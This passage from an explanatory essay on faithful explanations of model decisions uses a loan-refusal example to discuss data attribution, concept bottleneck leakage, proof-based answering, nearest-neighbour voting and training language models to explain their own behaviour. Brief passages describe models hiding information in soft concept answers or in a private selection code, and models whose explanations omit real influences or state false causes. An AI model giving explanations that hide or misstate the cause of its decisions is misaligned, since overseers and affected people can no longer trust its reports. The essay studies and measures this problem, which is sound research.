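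Sindlinger and colleagues' results are less favourable to influence functions. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences relevant to chosen facts, then looked only at facts that the first model had learned and the second hadn't. Of the ten most influential sentences for each fact, only 19 percent on average mentioned both names in the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66 percent mentioned just one.

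The scores may still be right. For less common names, the researchers had also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two, and those sentences may have helped the model learn the fact. But 22 percent of the top sentences were fragments without a main verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the scaling to length 1, which gives a name more weight in a very short text.

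Because methods disagree, the examples shown can depend on which method is used. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

### From the training data to the refusal

Suppose the bank retrains its model without the 300 records that give a year of birth before 1900, and the new model approves the woman's form. If the result holds over several training runs, it is strong evidence that those records led to her refusal. It would still be uncertain whether the birth years or something else about the records mattered. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) notes that a shared topic, a shared source or a repeated phrase can each seem to explain why a group of documents was influential. The 300 records, for example, might all come from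 one branch with careless clerks and many bad loans.

The records would also be of little use to her. They help explain why the model refuses forms like hers, but she needs to know which entry on her own form led to the refusal. The records are more useful to the bank, which can fix them before it trains the next model.

A past case with a different outcome could still help her. If the bank had approved someone with almost the same income, debts and year of birth, she could ask what made the difference, whether or not the model was trained on that person's record.

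## Can design or training make an explanation faithful?

The explanations so far have been for finished models that were not designed to be explained. The bank could instead build a model that must base its decisions on text the applicant can read, or train its present model to give accurate reasons.

### Deciding from the answers to questions

A question-based classifier turns each input into answers to a list of questions, then combines the answers with a rule. Suppose a clinic uses one to spot flu in doctors' notes. A language model processes each note and answers three questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The rule is

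score = −1 + 2(fever) + 1.5(cough) − 1(vaccinated),

and the probability of flu is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Three yes answers give a score of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. The explanation is the sum itself: from a starting score of −1, fever added 2, cough added 1.5 and vaccination subtracted 1. The note can affect the result only through the three answers. A patient can also work out that without the cough the score would have been 0 and the probability 0.5.

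Now suppose the note does mention a fever, but the patient's daughter had it. The correct answers would give a score of −0.5 and a probability of 0.38. The statement that the "fever" answer added 2 is still faithful, although the patient had no fever. The sum also can't show why the language model answered "yes", because that model is as opaque as any other. The design does make the opaque step easier to check, because a nurse can find out whether a patient has a fever much more easily than whether a flu diagnosis is right.

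*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used this design to predict the brain activity of three people listening to podcasts. GPT-4 wrote 674 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence describes a physical action. Smaller language models answered them for each stretch of ten words, and a linear formula turned the answers into predictions. The predictions' average correlation with the real activity was 0.116, which was 26 percent higher than for an older readable method based on word statistics and 7 percent lower than for the best method based on a language model's activations.

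A formula with 674 terms is exact but hardly readable. For one listener, though, just 29 questions scored 0.122, compared with 0.118 for the older method with 985 features.

Asking a language model hundreds of questions about every input is slow, so Benara and colleagues also trained a small network to give all the answers at once. Its answers differed from the language model's 11.5 percent of the time, yet the average correlation fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. Each prediction draws on many answers, so individual mistakes tend to average out. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that any particular answer is right.

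Information pursuit asks one question at a time, as a doctor might with a patient. It chooses the question whose answer should reduce uncertainty the most, and stops when confidence in the prediction is high enough. It measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. If flu has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. Suppose asking about fever would move the probability to 0.9 or 0.1, where the entropy is 0.47 bits. Asking about a cough would move it to 0.7 or 0.3, where the entropy is 0.88 bits. The program asks about fever because the expected reduction in entropy is 0.53 bits, compared with 0.12 bits for the cough.

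Computing these gains requires a statistical model of how all the answers and labels vary together, which is often impractical. *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for such a model by training a network to choose the questions directly. *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (2023) uses GPT-3 to write the questions and CLIP to answer them for images, and *IP-CRR* (2025) applies the method to radiologists' reports on chest scans.

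This method predicts the label from the questions and answers so far using a second neural network rather than a simple rule, as *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (2023) explains. The list of answers records everything that network received, but it doesn't show how much each answer affected the prediction. Someone could try all eight combinations of answers to three questions, but 20 questions have more than a million combinations.

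### When an answer carries more than its meaning

Most research on this design is about images. Researchers call the questions "concepts", for example "has black wings". They call the system a concept bottleneck model because the information has to pass through the concepts. Each concept passes on only a yes or a no in a "hard" model, and a probability or a list of numbers in a "soft" model.

A soft model's answers can contain hidden information. Suppose the clinic trains the answering model and the rule together, and the model passes probabilities to the rule. The model might learn to give "fever" a probability of 0.99 for patients with flu and 0.90 for patients with pneumonia. The reader sees both as "fever: yes". If the rule gives fever a weight of 40, the difference of 0.09 moves the score by 3.6, more than any answer did in the original rule. Researchers call this leakage. In an example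 from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model classifies someone as male partly by encoding the name of a basketball team within the concept "young".

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared two or three hard designs with three soft ones and an ordinary network on three image datasets. The table gives their final classification accuracy.

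| Images | Ordinary network | Soft models | Hard models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 73% | 70–74% | 72–73% |
| PartImageNet | 77% | 71–75% | 9–10% |
| Pascal-Part | 89% | 80–83% | 52–70% |

On the birds, the readable designs lost almost no accuracy. But the hard models failed on PartImageNet, which has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, even though they got about 98 percent of the concepts right. Even a classifier given the correct yes-or-no value of every concept reached only about 12 percent accuracy. The soft models' 71 to 75 percent must therefore have come largely from information that the correct yes-or-no values don't contain.

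One way to measure leakage is to compare how much the model's answers and the correct answers each reveal about the label:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)), averaged over the concepts.

Here ĉ is the model's answer, c is the correct answer and y is the label. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in the hard models and more in the soft ones.

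A low leakage score doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, however. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.05 to 0.11 for three designs and 0.002 for a fourth. The fourth scored so low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept answers carry no extra information, but they don't affect the decision either.

Hard answers can also mislead if the model doesn't base them on the features they describe. Alshami and colleagues tested the bird models on artificial pictures in which one of a species' features had been replaced. Both hard and soft models detected the new feature in only 28 to 34 percent of cases, worse than guessing. Earlier researchers had suggested that such models memorise which features go with each species. If so, a model may in effect recognise the species first and then fill in the features to match, and the explanation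 "a cardinal, because it is red" would reverse cause and effect.

Some leakage may be worth accepting. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model with no concept for scales, for instance, will struggle to identify reptiles unless it gets that information some other way. Critics worry that leakage makes the effects of correcting a wrong concept unpredictable. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that corrections can still work, provided training also penalises errors the model makes when given the correct value of every concept.

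That trade-off is reasonable for a radiologist who wants accurate predictions and a way to correct them, but less so for someone who wants the reason for a decision, because the leaked information may be the reason. Espinosa Zarlenga also says that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if the list is incomplete. This seems wrong for a hard model with a simple rule, because the answers and the rule fully explain its predictions even if it predicts badly.

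### Answering from selected sentences or a proof

A decision can also be made to pass through sentences. In one design, a first network selects a few sentences from a document, and a second network answers from those alone. The other sentences can't influence the second network directly, but they can influence which sentences the first one selects, and that selection can itself carry information. If the bank trained the two networks together, the first might learn to select the applicant's address whenever it detects a bad risk. The second would learn that an address means "refuse", much as the verbalizers in Dingeto's small artificial models developed private codes with their reconstructors. The applicant would see a refusal that appeared to be based on her address.

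A proof makes such a code harder to hide, because the reader can check whether the answer follows from the text. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) starts from a possible answer and works backwards. For the copper spoon, it might generate the premises "copper is a metal" and "metals conduct heat", which earlier systems had to retrieve. It then uses the same model to assess whether each premise is true and whether the two together imply the answer. It can also treat a premise as a new statement to prove, building a proof with several levels.

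Users judged that more than 70 percent of the proofs clearly showed how the answer followed from a set of facts, and the system's answers were about as accurate as before. Tafjord and colleagues call a proof faithful if the answer follows from it, and truthful if it reflects the model's own beliefs. Neither property explains why the model generated these premises rather than others. A model's agreement that metals conduct heat is also a fairly weak sign of belief, since when asked, a model may agree with a statement it would never have used by itself. Still, if the model holds a false belief about copper, a user can see in the proof exactly which line to correct.

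### Letting past cases vote

Similar past cases explain an ordinary network's output poorly because the network doesn't use them when it computes that output, whereas a k-nearest-neighbour classifier does. The classifier computes an embedding of the new case, finds the k past cases with the closest embeddings, and outputs their most common label. If k is 20 and 14 of the 20 nearest past applicants were refused, the classifier outputs a refusal, and those 20 records faithfully explain the vote.

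Voting can match the accuracy of a network's ordinary final layer. *iStructTab* (2026) describes a network that classifies lesions from images and patient data. Its ordinary final layer was right 85.17 percent of the time. A vote among neighbours in the network's embeddings was right 79.1 percent of the time with one neighbour and 85.7 percent with 20. *GraphNNK* (2026) uses a weighted vote and lists each training example that counted and its weight. At one point in training, this vote raised accuracy from 77.9 to 82.7 percent, but it generally did worse than the ordinary layer with the final version of the network. The result evidently depends on how good the embeddings are when the vote is taken.

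The bank can't use such a vote to explain its existing model. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023), which attaches simple classifiers to a network's internal representations, states that the examples faithfully explain those classifiers but not the original network. A classifier and the network may use the same embeddings and reach the same decision in different ways.

Even for the voting program, the explanation covers only the last step. The applicant can see that a record with the birth year 1897 counted toward her refusal, but not why the network placed that record close to hers. The bank can calculate exactly how deleting the record would change the vote, since the next nearest case would take its place. But if the network learned its embeddings from the same records, training it without that one might have changed which cases are close, and the bank would have to retrain the network to find out.

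### Training a model on experiments about itself

Training can leave the target model's design alone and try to improve what it writes about itself. This needs correct explanations to learn from. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, obtained them by experiment, for three types of question:

- What kind of input activates this internal feature? A feature here is a direction in the space of activations. For each one, the correct answer is the description that best allows another language model to predict which words activate it.
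- What happens to the output if an activation changes? The researchers ran the target model on "Paris is the capital of", copied in an activation from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and to what.
- What happens if part of the input disappears? They added a line such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question, ran the model with and without it, and recorded both answers.

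They then fine-tuned one copy of the target model for each type of question. Each copy receives the question, plus the feature or activation if there is one, and learns to write the recorded result. They gave other models the same training to test whether a model explains itself better than other models explain it. The table shows how often each explainer's statement about Qwen3-8B exactly matched the experimental result.

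| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Changing an activation | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training clearly helped, and Qwen learned to explain Qwen better than Llama did. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, but the hint results may have a simpler explanation. To predict what Qwen would answer without the hint, a copy of Qwen can answer the question itself, while Llama has to predict a different model's answer. Anyone could get the same information by giving Qwen the question without the hint, so it isn't privileged.

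The results for internal features also seem to depend on whether the explainer's activations resemble the target's, which is more a matter of format than self-knowledge. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, a trained copy's descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to the known descriptions, compared with 70.3 for Qwen and 58.5 for reusing the description of the most similar feature in the training data. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model, scored 77.0. A Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first trained a layer to convert the target's activations into the larger model's format.

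The trained explainers learned only from single features, but they generalised to some extent to whole activations, which combine many features. On a score based on how well a description predicts the activations, Llama 3.1 8B reached 49.7 when it described itself, compared with 43.3 for the best of five untrained attempts and 21.1 for trained Qwen. It also learned quickly, reaching 71 to 89 percent of its final scores with 0.8 percent of the training data. But each explainer was tested only on the type of question it had trained on. Nobody tested whether learning about hints helps a model describe its features.

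### Explaining the model as it is now

If the bank trains its loan model to give better reasons, the training may also change its decisions. The reasons might then describe how the model made decisions before the training. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by training a copy and leaving the target model unchanged. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a single model both makes the decisions and explains them.

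They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour while holding that behaviour roughly in place. Training reduced

L = L_explanation + λ · KL(original behaviour, current behaviour),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets how strongly the model must stick to its old answers. Some answers changed anyway. In those cases, where the old explanation no longer fitted, the new model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79 percent of the time for hints, 82 percent for judgements of people's conduct and 63 percent for refusals. It had never received an explanation of the new behaviour.

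Without the second term, behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. When Guo and colleagues controlled how many of the training explanations were right about the model's current behaviour, the effect appeared at 70 percent and disappeared at 60 percent. They think this agreement between explanations and behaviour is an important condition, although an experiment with different learning rates gave evidence that it doesn't fully explain the effect.

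They also copied activations between runs and measured how much this changed the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the second term. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a matching answer, because it suggests the explanation depends on some of the same internal states as the behaviour. But the explanations were very narrow. Each model learned one task and stated only how its answer would change if one part of the prompt were missing.

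### Rewarding the right reasons

In ordinary use, a model explaining its own answer has to identify the causes without help. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models to do this, with rewards based on the insertion and hint tests. An explanation earns a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

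The trained models' score is the correlation between whether an insertion changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it, a yes-or-no version of Siegel and colleagues' measure. If 50 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the explanations mention 40 of those 50 and 10 of the others, the score is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6. Training on random words raised the score from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. Training on hints about a user's or teacher's opinion raised it to 0.664 and 0.607, although the paper gives the same two figures for a different task, in which the models only had to predict whether a hint mattered.

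On that task, models that had learned to predict correctly whether an insertion changed their answer still didn't mention it when they explained themselves, and often wrote that the word had no effect. Identifying a cause and stating it in an explanation are evidently separate skills.

The rewarded models did well on new sets of questions but poorly on a new kind of insertion. Llama trained on random words scored only 0.178 on opinions, and training on opinions didn't help with random words. Before training, Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions mattered, and they never updated that list. Part of the improvement may have come from the model's answers shifting to match the list, not from better explanations.

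Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain of thought if it allows a second model to predict the target model's answer to a related question. When a chain fails, the target model rewrites it to state outright that a hint influenced the answer, and then trains on the rewritten version. For gpt-oss-120b, this improved the detection of influential hints by about 35 points on the measure

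√(share of real influences detected × share of non-influences correctly cleared).

The improvement was only 2 percentage points on a wider range of related questions, such as those asking for the least instead of the most. The training also didn't carry over to hints that argue against an option instead of for it. It should have if the model had learned to report its reasons more accurately in general. It seems more likely that the model learned to recognise a certain kind of hint and report following it. That is useful, but a loan model with the same training might faithfully report the influence of a clerk's opinion and still cite the woman's debts when the cause was her year of birth.

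### Real behaviour and stated rules

Planted hints are an easy test because everyone knows where to look for the cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected causes from ordinary use. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a line of code that adds "min" to a random number below "max". When "min" is 2 and "max" is 10, the code can return 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The mistake appeared in only one of 30 attempts after an investigating agent renamed the variables "a" and "b", so the familiar names had evidently misled Gemma.

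Karvonen and colleagues gathered thousands of such experiments and trained two Qwen models to predict, yes or no, whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The training generalised well, and the models also improved on planted hints, which they had never seen in training, and came close to Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model that predicted from the text alone. But after the same training, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own, so the researchers found no evidence of privileged access. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and a third tool that reads activations didn't help Opus predict the edits' effects. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that worked.

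Training the models to write free-form explanations worked less well. On new cases, the explanations helped weak models predict the target's behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The models had learned to imitate the form of a well-tested explanation without reliably making true claims.

Another way to make an explanation accurate is to change the behaviour it describes. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B write rules for how it handles certain kinds of request, then rewarded agreement between the rules and its responses. When they trained the rules to fit the responses, an outside model could correctly predict 92 percent of refusals, up from 36 percent. When they trained the responses to fit the rules, the share of harmful requests the model complied with in a standard test fell from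 15.0 to 0.5 percent.

Agreement means little if a rule fits almost any response, as "I respond appropriately" does. The outside model's 92 percent suggests that the rules were specific, and Pres and colleagues also ran an experiment where the model couldn't get a higher reward by being vague. The model had learned to imitate 100 biased coins and had to state each coin's probability of heads. The reward was the logarithm of the probability of its own flips under the stated bias. For seven heads in ten flips, stating 0.7 gives a reward of −6.1 and stating 0.5 gives −6.9. After training with this reward, the stated biases accounted for 64 percent of the variation in the model's flips on coins left out of that training, up from 24 percent.

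The bank might well prefer to change the model's behaviour. It could have its loan model output the rule that applicants are refused if their repayments exceed 40 percent of income, and train the model until its decisions match that rule. The woman's refusal would then probably fit the rule, since her repayments are at 43 percent. But the impossible year of birth could still be enough to cause a refusal by itself, and forms with both problems would never reveal this. To check, the bank would have to test the model on forms with low debts and impossible birth years, and keep those forms out of training so that the model couldn't learn the right response only for them.
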